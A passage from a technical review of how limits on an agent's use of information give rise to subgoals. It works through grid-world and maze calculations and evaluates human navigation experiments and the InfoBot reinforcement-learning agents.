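D( P_new ‖ P_old ) ≤ δ

where P_old and P_new are the distributions of experiences before and after the change, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and δ is the agent's capacity for change. If a state is out of reach, the algorithm adds another one between it and the default policy, at a distance of δ from the default. In their example, an agent takes a 30-step random walk along a line and wants to finish in one region and avoid another. When the researchers moved the centre of the desired region from 2 to 2.5, they found that it was no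 longer within reach, and the algorithm inserted an intermediate state.

The new state comes from the agent's limits, not from a doorway or a list of landmarks. Its position still depends on the original goal, the default policy, the capacity δ and a threshold ε, which sets how different two probabilities must be before the agent distinguishes them. An agent with a larger capacity could reach the desired region in one change and would not need the intermediate state.

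## What happens when information is priced differently

The trade-off weight β sets how heavily the agent is penalised for using information, and changing it can change which states look like subgoals. The result also depends on whether the modeller penalises information about the goal, information about the agent's position, or changing from one plan to another.

### One junction at several prices

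The T-shaped maze shows the effect of the price in its simplest form. (The figures for this maze, here and below, are new calculations.) Suppose a wrong turn at the junction costs the agent an amount of utility Δ. Deciding how much goal information to use is then a rate-distortion problem, the engineer's problem of how many bits a signal needs if some errors are acceptable. With β in nats per unit of utility, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, the best policy turns the wrong way with probability

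ε = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

and uses h(p) − h(ε) bits, where p is the probability of the west goal and h is the entropy of a two-way choice. This holds as long as ε is smaller than the probability of the less likely goal. Otherwise the agent does best to ignore the goal and always turn towards the likelier one.

| βΔ | Bits used at odds of 50:50 | Bits used at odds of 90:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
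| 2 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.47 |

When the two goals are equally likely, the agent uses some goal information for any βΔ above zero. When the western goal is 90% likely, it uses none until βΔ exceeds ln 9 (about 2.2), because always turning west is wrong only 10% of the time. Even at βΔ = 3, it turns east on only 55% of journeys to the eastern goal.

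The effect of raising the price of information depends on the goal distribution. In the maze with four goals, where the two western goals have a probability of 45% each, the odds are 90:10 at the first junction and even at the western fork. If a wrong turn carries the same penalty at both, raising the price removes the subgoal at the first junction and leaves the one at the western fork.

A value of β also can't be interpreted without knowing the rewards. Suppose the agent corrects a wrong turn at once and loses two steps. With the penalty per step in van Dijk's thesis, Δ is 2 and the threshold for 90:10 odds is β = 1.1. With the discounted reward that van Dijk and colleagues used in 2010, Δ is 0.17 and the threshold is about 13.

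### Landmarks in an open room

The most detailed study of what happens at high prices uses grids without any doors or inner walls. Archer, Catenacci Volpi, Bröker and Polani, in *A space of goals*, charge the agent 1 for each step and also for its decision information, which is the information it uses about its state over the whole journey. They treat the total as a distance, and call it free energy:

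F = expected number of steps + (1/β) × decision information

One bit therefore counts as much as 1/β steps. At β = 100 a bit counts for only 0.01 of a step, and at β = 0.01 it counts for 100 steps.

These distances depend on direction. On a 5 by 5 grid with the four compass moves and β at 100, going from a corner to the centre takes 5.42 bits and going back takes 1.42. An agent heading for a corner needs only two of the four moves and the walls stop it from going too far, whereas it can overshoot the centre in any direction.

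Archer and colleagues mapped an 11 by 11 grid, placing squares close together if the free energy between them is low. At β = 100 the map is a flat grid. As β falls to 0.1, the corners, which are farthest apart in the original grid, move towards each other until the map looks like a net wrapped round a ball. Archer and colleagues call this distorted space a cognitive geometry.

They then looked for intermediate states that an agent could visit without adding much to the cost:

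F(s→s′) + F(s′→g) ≈ F(s→g)

On a 7 by 7 grid where the agent can also move diagonally, β was set to 0.07, so one bit of information counts as much as about 14 steps. Corners were intermediate states more often than any other squares. In one example, the goal is only three moves away, and going through the corner nearest the goal takes at least seven moves but lowers the total cost by about 19%. The agent can reach the corner with little information about its position, then leave along the diagonal by repeating a single move.

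This is good evidence that economising on information can pick out landmarks where there are no bottlenecks. But the corners' role also depends on the small penalty for hitting a wall. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is and loses only one step, so a fixed mix of moves north, east and north-east will eventually bring it to the north-east corner from anywhere. Archer and colleagues say that a much larger penalty for hitting walls would make agents avoid walls and corners, especially when information use is heavily penalised.

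A rough calculation shows how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose an agent with four moves is following a wall towards a corner. If it tosses a coin between the useful move and the move into the wall, it needs two steps on average to advance one square, and one of them hits the wall. If it always picks the useful move, it needs one step and one bit, measured against the coin toss. With an extra penalty w for each collision, the coin toss is cheaper as long as

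1/β > 1 + w

At β = 0.07, a penalty of about 13 steps would be enough to make the agent pay attention to the wall.

### The price of changing plans

The largest saving in the study comes at β = 0.01, where one bit of information counts as much as 100 steps. The agent starts in a corner of the 7 by 7 grid, and its goal is the next square along the wall. Its best single policy uses nearly the same mix of moves in every square, which keeps sending it back into the corner. On each move it steps towards the goal with a probability of only about 0.016, and the total cost is 73.9. If the agent first heads for the square diagonally inwards from the corner and then follows a second policy to the goal, the total cost falls to 10.92.

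This calculation doesn't include a cost for changing policies. A switching cost of about 63 steps would cancel the whole saving. At this price, 63 steps are equivalent to 0.63 bits, so dividing the journey would leave the agent worse off if it needed even one full bit to know which policy to follow. Archer and colleagues acknowledge the omission. They suggest that the missing cost is the information about which subgoal is active, summed over every decision because their agent has no memory. They also think that using several policies may sometimes have a lower total cost even with this term included, but that depends on a quantity they have yet to model.

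A theorem limits the problem by showing that dividing the journey cannot lower its free energy if the two policies never take the agent through the same state, apart from the subgoal itself. In that case, the agent's position determines which policy applies, so the agent doesn't need to remember it.

However, the theorem can fail if dividing the journey also changes the default against which decision information is measured, which is the agent's average choice of actions. For example, suppose three squares form an L, and the agent moves east and then north to get from the first to the third. At near-perfect performance, this takes 2.42 bits measured against its average moves on the way to the third square. If the square at the bend is a subgoal, the two legs take only 1.42 bits in total, even though the agent makes the same two moves and the legs overlap only at the bend. The apparent reduction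 comes entirely from giving each leg its own default without counting the information needed to change defaults.

### What the agent would do without information

Every information cost compares what the agent does with a default, which is how it would act without the information in question. Archer and colleagues compare several costs that researchers have used for sequences of decisions, and observe that they typically differ in this default:

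- Control information uses a default in which all actions are equally likely.
- Discounted information uses the agent's average choice of actions over a fixed distribution of states, usually uniform, and gives later decisions less weight.
- Decision information uses the average over the states that the agent actually passes through on its way to the goal, and weights all decisions equally.
- Information-to-go also counts how surprising each new state is, measured against a uniform distribution of states.

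The argument for decision information is that the alternatives can penalize the agent for the wrong things. If the goal is always to the north or east, for example, half of the actions are never useful, but control information penalizes the agent for ruling them out at every step.

The choice of default matters a great deal for subgoals. The table gives the bits that each decision contributes in the T-shaped maze when a perfect agent goes from the foot of the stem to the western goal. (It leaves out the discounting.)

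| Cost | Each stem square | Junction | First square of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal information | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discounted information | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Decision information | 2.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Only goal information singles out the junction. Its default is the agent's behaviour on the same square averaged over both goals, so it counts only the information about the goal. With control information, every square counts for 2 bits because the agent always picks one move out of four. With the other two measures, the stem has the highest values, because most squares in the maze call for a move west when the goal is in the west. Information-to-go also adds 3 bits for every move, since the maze has eight squares. This acts as an extra penalty per step, which helps to explain why agents that minimise information-to-go still head for their goals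 when information is weighted heavily.

These costs are reasonable measures of how much an agent has to attend to its position. But a researcher who looked for subgoals among the peaks of decision information would choose the stem over the junction. Control information has the advantage that shuffling the action names cannot change it.

An agent's default policy may also change with experience. In the random-walk example from Amir and colleagues, the agent needs an intermediate state when its default policy has a mean of 0. When the mean is 1.09, it can reach both that state and the desired region within the same 1-bit limit. The agent can therefore use the intermediate state as a stage in learning and stop using it once its default policy has shifted.

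### Goal information against position information

An agent may find it easier to remember its goal than to keep track of where it is, or the reverse. Van Dijk and colleagues allow for this with a number α between 0 and 1:

min over π(a|s,g) of [ (1 − α) I(G;A|S) + α I(S;A|G) − β E[U(S,G,A)] ]

A high α penalises information about position more than information about the goal. Van Dijk varied α in a six-room world and found that an agent performing imperfectly can use more of one kind and less of the other without doing any worse. If it knows its position more precisely, it can consider its goal in less detail. He concludes that α does not matter for optimal behaviour, because a perfect agent needs a certain amount of each kind whatever the value of α.

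This conclusion does not hold in general, because two equally short routes can require different mixtures of goal and position information. Suppose an agent starts in the south-west square of a block of four, and its goal is equally likely to be the north-west or the north-east square. If it always goes north first, it uses no goal information at the start. But on the way to the north-east square it has to know its position to change from north to east, which takes 2 bits over the two moves. If it instead chooses its first move towards the north-east square by tossing a coin, it needs only 1 bit of position information, but it uses 0.31 bits of goal information at the start. Averaged over both goals, tossing the coin costs less than always going north once α exceeds 0.38. Whether the agent uses goal information in the starting square therefore depends on the relative price, although it performs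 perfectly either way.

### Paying for the whole journey

The original method for minimising relevant information treats the distribution over states as fixed. It can make each decision cheaper, but it does not consider that the agent could go somewhere with easier decisions. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, correct this by charging for the information used now plus the information that the agent expects to use on the rest of its journey:

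I(s) = H(A) − H(A|s) + E[I(s′)]

They tested the idea on an agent crossing a river from west to east. Each move costs 1, or 10 if the agent is in the water. One dry route runs over land in the north. Two others run over lily pads, where half the jumps land one cell too far north or south, so the agent has to watch its position closely. A second land route, in the south, ends in a strip of water.

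A perfect agent that saved information one decision at a time was equally likely to take the northern land route or the lily pads next to it, and used about 1.04 bits per decision. An agent that looked ahead took the northern land route whenever it could and used 0.78 bits per decision, with no loss of performance. It used more information in the first five steps, while it was choosing its route. Penalising information use over the whole journey can therefore make an early fork more important. By contrast, the agent in van Dijk and colleagues' grid puts off using goal information for as long as it can.

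The saving from looking ahead depends on the price of information. As β fell, the saving shrank to about 10% and then disappeared, and at the lowest values the agent that looked ahead did slightly worse. Van Dijk and Polani suggest that simple short-term strategies may be good enough when near-perfect performance isn't needed, especially since predicting future costs is itself a burden. In the thesis, van Dijk adds that the preference for the land route would disappear in a small enough world, and that a lower discount factor would weaken the effect of looking ahead.

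The river example also shows how an assumed distribution over states can distort estimates of the information a policy uses. The original method, which treated all cells as equally likely, estimated that perfect performance required 0.86 bits per decision. The same policy used 1.07 bits per decision when measured over the cells the agent actually visited.

### Could energy or time fix the price?

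If researchers could measure how much of a resource an agent uses to process one bit, β would be a property of the agent instead of a setting in the model. Energy is the obvious candidate, since the argument for informational economy starts from it. *Efficiency–Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation* (2026) models navigation as a trade-off between the energy used to move and the energy used to process information. When both are measured in the same unit and utility is counted in steps, β is the energy used per step divided by the energy used per bit.

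The blowfly figure of about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit allows a rough check on these values of β. At β = 0.01, one bit counts as much as 100 steps, so a step would have to use only 100 ATP molecules. At β = 0.07, it would have to use 700. Moving a leg uses far more, because contracting a muscle takes many millions of motor molecules that each consume ATP. If a bit used in a decision took about as much ATP as a bit from the eye, β would be very large, and the fly would have no reason to drift into corners to save information.

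Bits used in decisions may take much more energy than bits from the eye. The energy shares that van Dijk cites for the fly's eye and the human brain do not settle this, because they do not show the energy used per bit. But as the evidence stands, the energy argument supports results for perfect performance, such as the preferred paths between doorways, more than results that need a very low β, because even a tiny saving can decide between two otherwise equally good routes.

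Time may be a more important cost than energy. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent takes longer to act in a state the more its policy there departs from its average choice of actions:

RT(s) = RT₀ + m D( π(a|s) ‖ p(a) )

Here RT₀ is the time needed for the movement itself and m is the time needed per unit of information. The formula is based on classic experiments by psychologist William Edmund Hick, in which people's response times rose roughly in line with the information needed to choose a response. The simulations use an arbitrary value of 1 for m, but an experimenter could estimate it.

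Suppose, for illustration, that each bit takes a walker a fifth of a second and each step half a second. A bit then takes as long as 0.4 steps, so β is 2.5. For β to be 0.07, each bit would have to delay the walker by about seven seconds. That seems implausible for someone crossing a familiar room, but it might be realistic for someone who has to stop and read a map.

A measured time cost would still apply only to the conditions in which it was measured. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, asked 200 people to learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. When the time limit was cut from two seconds to one, people's choices depended less on the image, and they earned less reward. They also more often pressed the key that was most useful overall when another key was better for the image shown. Lai and Gershman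 fitted their models to each person separately. In the model that best captured how people learned, β changed during the task according to both the person's capacity and the reward they were aiming for. A single value of β is therefore unlikely to be right for a species, or even for one person.

### What survives a range of prices

A modeller who cannot measure the price of information can try many prices and keep only the subgoals that appear at every plausible one. The junction in the T-shaped maze passes this test when its two goals are equally likely. It fails if the modeller also requires at least half a bit of goal information at each subgoal, because the junction has less than that when βΔ is below about 2.1.

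The landmarks in the open grid are less stable when β changes. At β = 100, an agent going from one corner to the next along the same wall tends to pass through the square diagonally next to its goal. At β = 0.07, the corners themselves are the most common waypoints, and at β = 0.01, an agent leaving a corner does best to head inwards first. Archer and colleagues show convincingly that penalising information heavily reorganises space, but each of these landmarks appears only within a particular range of values of β.

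Wu and Sims found a more stable pattern. They trained agents on two grids with hazards, one with holes in the ice and one with a cliff, and raised the penalty on information from 0 to 5. (They call this penalty β, so a high value discourages the use of information, the reverse of the usage here.) As the penalty rose, the predicted reaction time fell to its minimum across much of each grid. It stayed high near the goal and the holes, and on the narrow safe path above the cliff. Mistakes are especially harmful in these places, so the agent keeps using information there after the rising penalty has stopped it elsewhere. The pattern's stability depends on the assumed rewards. If the holes were harmless, the agent would have less reason to steer carefully around them, even on the same map.

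For groupings of goals, the corresponding test is whether merging the classes of a finer grouping can produce the coarse one. This can fail with six equal rooms in a row. Two classes would put the border between the third and fourth rooms, but three classes of two rooms each would put those two rooms together. An agent that had the capacity for a third class would have to move its existing border as well as add a new one.

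Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, study this property because the complexity that a system can support may change over time, and updating its representation also takes resources. *Space Emerges from What We Know* similarly argues that an organism would build on its coarse picture of the world, since starting again would take a lot of resources and be biologically implausible. In numerical experiments on the general method, Charvin (2026), in *Structure and Information Parsimony*, found that coarse groupings were usually almost contained in finer ones. They came closest to full containment near bifurcations, the values of the trade-off weight at which the best grouping changes its form.

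## Whether the subgoals of people and trained agents follow the tasks they face

On the relational reading, an agent's subgoals should follow its mix of tasks. An experiment can test this only if it varies that mix while keeping the map the same.

An experimenter who gives everyone the same tasks can check only whether a model fits people's choices under one assumed distribution of tasks. For example, if people treated the junction of the T-shaped maze as a subgoal, odds of 50:50 and 90:10 would fit equally well, and the experimenter could not tell which mattered. To test how the distribution affects subgoals, the experimenter has to vary it, either by giving different people different tasks on the same map or by changing each person's tasks partway through.

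### The best hierarchy for a set of tasks

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, define the best way to divide a world relative to a set of tasks. Their agent splits a map into regions and has an option for getting from each region to each of its exits. It uses the same options for every task. A division scores well if a large share of the policies open to the agent would solve all its tasks by the chosen shortest routes:

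score = Π (1/kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the number of alternatives at the i-th decision the agent must make to produce the solutions. Once an option has settled a decision, the agent can reuse it in other tasks without deciding again, so good options leave fewer factors in the product. The division with the highest score also needs the fewest bits to write down all the solutions, since the number of bits is Σ log₂ kᵢ. Solway and colleagues prove that this division also minimises the geometric mean number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution by trial and error.

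The best division of a world with four rooms puts the borders at the doorways. Compared with an agent that had no options, an agent with options for reaching the doorways learned a new journey faster, and one with options for reaching corners learned more slowly. This approach is close to informational economy, but it counts the bits in complete solutions, while van Dijk and colleagues count the information about the goal used in each choice.

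The definition works for any set of tasks, but Solway and colleagues assumed the same set, every shortest journey between two places, in all four of their experiments on people.

In the first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations by studying which locations were neighbours, without seeing a map. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere during later deliveries. The town had a single bottleneck, with one location on each side of it. After an adjustment for chance, people made one of these two locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. Every location had three neighbours and appeared equally often, on average, during training, so people had to work out the overall layout to find the bottleneck.

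The other experiments were smaller. Ten people asked to pick out the locations on a shortest route tended to start with the bottleneck. Another 21 people judged whether a given location lay on a shortest route, and responded faster when it was the bottleneck. A further 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Some versions had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer borders between the regions of the best division. Seventeen people mostly chose the solution with fewer crossings, and seven mostly chose the other. If those 24 people had no preference, a lead at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 3% of the time.

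These experiments give good evidence that people notice bottlenecks and use them in planning, but much weaker evidence about the role of the task distribution. In the bus-stop experiment, Solway and colleagues told people that deliveries would run between randomly selected locations, so the uniform distribution was part of the task people were given and not just a modelling assumption. But to show that people chose the bottleneck because of the deliveries they expected, they would have needed a second group whose deliveries all stayed in one half of the town.

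Solway and colleagues' calculations also produced something similar to van Dijk's crossing points. When several routes were equally short, the team had to pick one for the agent to follow. With some picks, the best division of the four-room world also isolated a square near the centre of a room. The team recognised this from earlier work on goal information, but attributed it to picks that happened to send many journeys through a few squares. To avoid it, they sampled 100,000 sets of routes and used the set whose traffic best matched the average over all shortest paths.

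This correction is sensible for predicting the average behaviour of people who break ties differently. But an agent that limits its use of goal information concentrates its journeys on preferred paths, so whether a square in the middle of a room becomes a subgoal may depend on how the agent breaks ties. Experiments on towns with an obvious bottleneck cannot show whether it does.

### Thirty maps and one assumed distribution

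Most models predict similar subgoals on maps with obvious bottlenecks, so Correa and colleagues tested people on more varied ones. From all 11,117 possible connected maps with eight locations, they kept 1,676 with enough long journeys and drew 30 of these at random. Each person learned one map. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included in the analysis.

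Each participant made 30 journeys between randomly chosen locations that were not neighbours, mixed with 30 one-step journeys. Correa and colleagues chose the one-step journeys to even out how often people visited each location, because otherwise people might have named the most familiar places as subgoals. They then asked people, in two different wordings, to pick a subgoal for each of ten journeys. They also asked where people would most like to be able to teleport.

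The comparison included Solway and colleagues' measure and a model from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) that infers clusters of closely connected locations. Correa and colleagues ran their own planning-time model with three search methods: a random walk, breadth-first search and iterative deepening, which looks for routes up to one step long, then up to two steps, and so on. Where a model needed a task distribution, they made every pair of different locations equally likely.

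The table shows how much better than random guessing each model predicted the choices people made when asked directly for a subgoal.

| Basis for predicting subgoals | Improvement over guessing (χ²) |
|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 |
| Planning time, iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning time, breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues' measure | 3,930 |
| Tomov and colleagues' clusters | 3,679 |
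| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
| Dividing the map by its weakest connections | 1,504 |
| Planning time, random walk | 687 |

Betweenness also fitted best for the other two questions. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for estimating planning time, although they doubt that people compute the shortest paths between all pairs of locations. The predictions from iterative deepening and the random walk use the same maps and task distribution, so the gap between them shows that the assumed search method can make a large difference to which subgoals a model predicts.

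No model in the comparison used goal information, so the ranking can't be used to judge informational subgoals. The study also can't show whether people's subgoals would change if their tasks did, because the mix of tasks was the same for all groups. Correa and colleagues did repeat their analysis with a task distribution that left out neighbouring pairs, to match the longer training journeys. The results were qualitatively similar, so the ranking holds under a small change in the modeller's assumptions.

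People's routes also don't always fit the subgoals they name. When people had earlier taken one of several shortest routes for a journey, the route was consistent with the subgoal they later named for it 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected from choosing at random among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically significant but small, perhaps partly because people named their subgoals minutes after making the journeys.

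Other cost measures can explain human subgoals too. According to *A space of goals*, Maisto and colleagues propose that people choose intermediate goals to minimise Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* treats planning as probabilistic inference and uses this to explain how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, including why some patients struggle with counterintuitive moves. When several measures lead to similar subgoals, a good fit for one does not establish that people are minimising that cost.

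### Changing the tasks on a fixed map

Tomov and colleagues made the manipulation that the relational reading calls for. In their model, people group locations into clusters, plan a route between clusters first, and fill in the steps afterwards. The model expects most journeys to stay within a cluster. Given a start s, the probability of a destination g is

p(g|s) ∝ 1 if s and g are in the same cluster, and p″ otherwise

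where p″ is a number between 0 and 1. Places that often occur together as the start and end of a journey should therefore end up in the same cluster, even if the layout gives no reason to group them.

Their first experiment used ten subway stations in a ring, numbered here from 1 to 10. Every station has two neighbours and the same betweenness, so the map has no bottlenecks. Each of 87 people made 80 journeys in a random order: 20 from station 1 to 3, 20 from 4 to 6, 20 from 10 to 7, and 20 between random stations. According to the model, these journeys should produce three clusters, containing stations 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10.

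People then had to travel from station 6 to station 1, which is five stops in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one border between clusters, and the route through station 7 crosses two. Two-thirds set off towards station 5. Tomov and colleagues argue that this was not a simple habit, because station 6 was never the start of a repeated journey and people had visited stations 5 and 7 equally often on average.

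In the second experiment, they removed station 10, which made the route through station 7 one stop shorter. One group's training journeys encouraged clusters that favoured the longer route, another group's favoured the shorter route, and a control group made only random journeys. The fourth and fifth experiments repeated this pair of designs with the whole map visible throughout, and the fifth had two control groups. The table gives the share of people who set off towards station 5. (Some of the percentages for the second and fifth experiments follow from the reported test statistics.)

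| Experiment | Map visible? | Route through station 5 | Training favoured station 5 | Random journeys only | Training favoured station 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Equally short | 67% of 87 | – | – |
| 2 | No | One stop longer | 68% of 78 | 48% of 87 | 42% of 76 |
| 4 | Yes | Equally short | 66% of 77 | – | – |
| 5 | Yes | One stop longer | 44% of 119 | 23% of 90 and 25% of 88 | 24% of 89 |

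The fifth experiment is the most convincing of these. People in the control groups could see the map and mostly took the shorter route, so they understood the layout. But training on a different mix of journeys raised the share who chose the longer route by about 20 percentage points. The effect was weaker than the model predicted, since most people still chose the shorter route. Tomov and colleagues suggest that planning without clusters is easy when the map is in view. Training that favoured the shorter route made no clear difference compared with training on random journeys in either experiment.

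The third experiment changed people's tasks partway through. In the first stage, 127 people repeatedly travelled from station 2 to 3, from 4 to 5 and from 10 to 7 on the ring of ten stations. The route from station 6 to station 1 through station 5 now crossed three borders, while the route through station 7 crossed two. By the end of this stage, 59% set off towards station 7. Tomov and colleagues then switched to the clusters of the first experiment without telling anyone, and the preference reversed.

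The preference at the end of the first stage was borderline (p = 0.05), but the change between the stages was clearer (p = 0.005). Response times give more direct evidence of where the borders were. During the first stage, people were slower to cross a border than to move within a cluster against the direction of training. Tomov and colleagues compared these moves because training had reinforced both kinds about equally often. The slower crossings therefore suggest that the divisions came from the tasks, since the ring itself has none.

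### Were people saving goal information?

These experiments support the relational reading's claim that subgoals depend on tasks. They give less support to the idea that people choose subgoals to save goal information, because that idea does not predict the same routes. (This comparison is a new calculation from van Dijk's definitions.)

In van Dijk's framework, an agent uses goal information when it departs from its average behaviour in a state. After training in the first experiment, the average move at station 5 is towards station 6, because of the repeated journeys from 4 to 6. A person travelling from 6 to 1 has to go against the average move three times on either route, at stations 5, 4 and 2 if they go through station 5, or at stations 8, 9 and 10 if they go through station 7. The repeated journeys were equally common and the random ones favour neither direction on average, so both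 routes need the same amount of goal information. An agent that tried to use less goal information would have no preference between them, but two-thirds of people chose the route through station 5.

The first stage of the third experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people look ahead to save goal information. The route through station 5 went against a habit at only two stations, 4 and 2, while the route through station 7 still did so at three. If the repeated journeys were about equally common, an agent that looked ahead in this way would have gone through station 5. People leaned towards station 7, as the clustering model predicts.

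This does not rule out every informational cost. People may be reducing the information they need about their position, the memory they use or the effort of planning, and the calculation counts none of these. Tomov and colleagues think that the planning model of McNamee and colleagues could explain the first, second, fourth and fifth experiments, because it weights journeys by how often they occur. They exclude Solway and colleagues' model because, they argue, its task distribution is fixed. It is fixed in the published calculations, but the model's definition allows any set of tasks, so ruling the model out would require recalculating the best divisions for the subway journeys.

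Rewards can affect people's routes too. In a seventh experiment, 174 people moved around a ring of ten gold mines, laid out like the subway. Mines in the same group of three or four always paid the same amount as each other, though that amount changed from time to time. People could choose any mine on 60 of the 100 training trials and had to reach a randomly assigned one on the rest. When they later had to travel from mine 6 to mine 1, 59% took the route that crossed fewer borders between groups (p = 0.03).

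Tomov and colleagues conclude that people cluster places with similar rewards, even though this similarity should be irrelevant to planning a route. The clustering could instead have arisen because the rewards changed the tasks. Someone free to choose could collect the highest payment at the nearest mine in the best group, so many journeys would have ended at the edge of a group. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

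### Agents trained to use little goal information

A researcher can control an artificial agent's tasks more tightly, and can estimate how much goal information it uses from its policy instead of asking it about subgoals. *InfoBot* brought the idea of van Dijk and Polani to neural networks by training agents to maximise

E[r] − β I(A;G|S)

where E[r] is the expected reward. A high β here makes goal information more expensive, the reverse of its meaning elsewhere in the report. The agent learns habits that suit many goals, and its decision states are those where it departs from these habits because of its current goal.

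Calculating the habits exactly would require an average over all the goals. *InfoBot* avoids this by having one part of the network turn the goal and state into a code Z, from which another part chooses the action. Training penalises the distance between the distribution of codes and a fixed bell curve q(Z). On average, this penalty equals

I(Z;G|S) + D( p(Z|S) ‖ q(Z) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is at least as large as the goal information in the action, so the penalty is an upper limit on that information. The second term can be positive even if the code carries no information about the goal, so a high penalty in some state is only approximate evidence of a decision there. The goal distribution still matters, because common goals contribute more to the average penalty during training.

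*InfoBot* trained its agents on several kinds of task. In one, the agent started in the first of two connected rooms and had to reach a square in the second. In another, it started in the middle room of nine and had to find an object in a randomly chosen outer room. Agents trained on the first task learned to follow walls, while those trained on the second went straight from doorway to doorway. The different goals may explain this, but the comparison cannot isolate their effect because the layouts also differed and the agents in the second task could see a much larger area around them.

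The penalty improved performance on new maps. In the nine-room task with larger rooms, agents trained with it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 24% for the same network without it. This is evidence that limiting goal information encourages reusable habits, whether or not the decision states make good subgoals.

To test the decision states, *InfoBot* gave new agents a bonus for visiting them in unfamiliar mazes. In five-room mazes, these agents succeeded 85% of the time, against 54% for agents using curiosity-driven exploration and 0% for agents given a bonus for reaching places they had rarely visited. *InfoBot* attributes the advantage to exploration that is "tuned to the family of tasks".

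That result has not held up well. When Modhe and colleagues reimplemented the methods, agents given the bonus for rarely visited places succeeded 99.7% of the time in the five-room mazes, compared with 79.1% for *InfoBot*. In mazes with six larger rooms, *InfoBot* did slightly better, at 90.9% against 86.8%. The usefulness of decision states for exploration therefore seems to depend on the maze and on implementation details, so it is a poor test of whether those states follow the training goals.

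One of *InfoBot*'s experiments varied the goals. Simulated bodies learning to walk or hop had no obvious destination, so the agent used states it had learned to value highly as stand-in goals. Agents that used low-value states instead earned less reward. The experiment compared only rewards, so it does not show whether the choice of goals also changed where the agents' decision states were.

Modhe and colleagues study agents that learn options instead of pursuing outside goals. They prove that the total information an agent uses about its option during a journey is at least as large as the information the option gives about where the journey ends. For example, if four equally likely options always lead to four different places, the agent has to use at least 2 bits along the way. The range of destinations therefore sets a minimum for the whole journey, while the layout helps determine where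 the agent uses those bits. Modhe and colleagues mapped this information in a four-room world and a maze with two different penalties. Because the options remained equally likely, this comparison tests the effect of the penalty on using information.

A more direct test would be to train copies of an agent in the same maze with different goal probabilities, then compare where they use new goal information. In the maze with four goals, for example, the peak in that use should move from the first junction to the western fork in a copy whose western goals come up 90% of the time. Each version would need several training runs, because two networks can learn different habits from the same tasks.

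The test would be harder for agents that choose their own experience. Klissarov and colleagues treat discovering subgoals and other temporal structure as a problem the agent itself faces, and they group methods by the assumptions they make when learning this structure from data. Such an agent's options, like Wayfarer's, affect which states it visits. To attribute a shift in subgoals to the training goals, a researcher would also have to record those visits, or train every copy on journeys with the same starting points and enough practice throughout the maze.

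## What informational pressure explains about goal-like structure, and what must be supplied

If subgoals follow an agent's tasks, the tasks must explain part of the structure. How much is left for informational pressure to explain depends on which of three claims is at issue, each stronger than the one before:

- Pressure organises behaviour that already serves a goal, for example by making an agent keep to the same paths.
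- Pressure is enough to produce subgoals once a modeller has supplied a world and a set of goals.
- Pressure alone produces goals, or something like them, in an agent that had none.

Van Dijk and colleagues call parsimony sufficient for subgoals to emerge, but they study only the decisions an agent makes "once a goal is given". They leave open how the agent comes to have its current goal, which could be a command to a dog or a predator's choice of prey.

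Van Dijk's thesis is less consistent. He calls parsimony a fully intrinsic drive and suggests that imposing cognitive constraints "may suffice" to explain some kinds of organisation. But he also traces that organisation to the agent's environment, goals and embodiment, and he assumes a second pressure that pushes a species to use any spare cognitive capacity to increase its fitness. Without some such benefit, an agent that economised on information would have no reason to keep any of its senses.

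### Taking away the pressure

If only the informational pressure is removed from the model, an agent that chooses at random among equally good moves still performs perfectly, but it no longer shows the preferred paths that van Dijk found. This is good evidence that the pressure organises behaviour.

The effect on subgoals depends on the layout. The junction in the T-shaped maze needs 1 bit with or without pressure, but on an open floor pressure makes more difference. Suppose again that one goal is four squares north of the start and an equally likely one is three squares north and three east, and that the agent can make only the four compass moves. The table shows how much new goal information each square contributes to an average journey. (These figures are new calculations, as are those for the wrap-around grid, the maze and the doorway below.)

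| Squares north of the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that puts off using goal information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent that tosses a coin between equally good moves | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Both agents use 1 bit in total, because neither goal lies on the way to the other and the completed route always reveals which goal the agent had. The agent under informational pressure uses the whole bit at one square, which gives it a clear subgoal that the other agent lacks. But this happens only if the agent limits the goal information it uses at each decision separately. An agent that limited only its total goal information over the journey would have no reason to prefer either policy.

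### Taking away the goals

With a single certain goal, there is no goal information and there are no informational subgoals. Pressure can still affect behaviour, as in Van Dijk's experiments with memory and with routes across a river, which each used a single task. In another experiment, an agent cleared obstacles because this made later decisions simpler, even though it did not improve performance. Clearing obstacles looks purposeful, and the reward function did not specify it, so this is some evidence that pressure can add a new aim to an existing one. The new aim still depends on the old one, since the agent clears obstacles to make its existing task easier. Van Dijk expects that clearing them might not be worthwhile if they came back more often.

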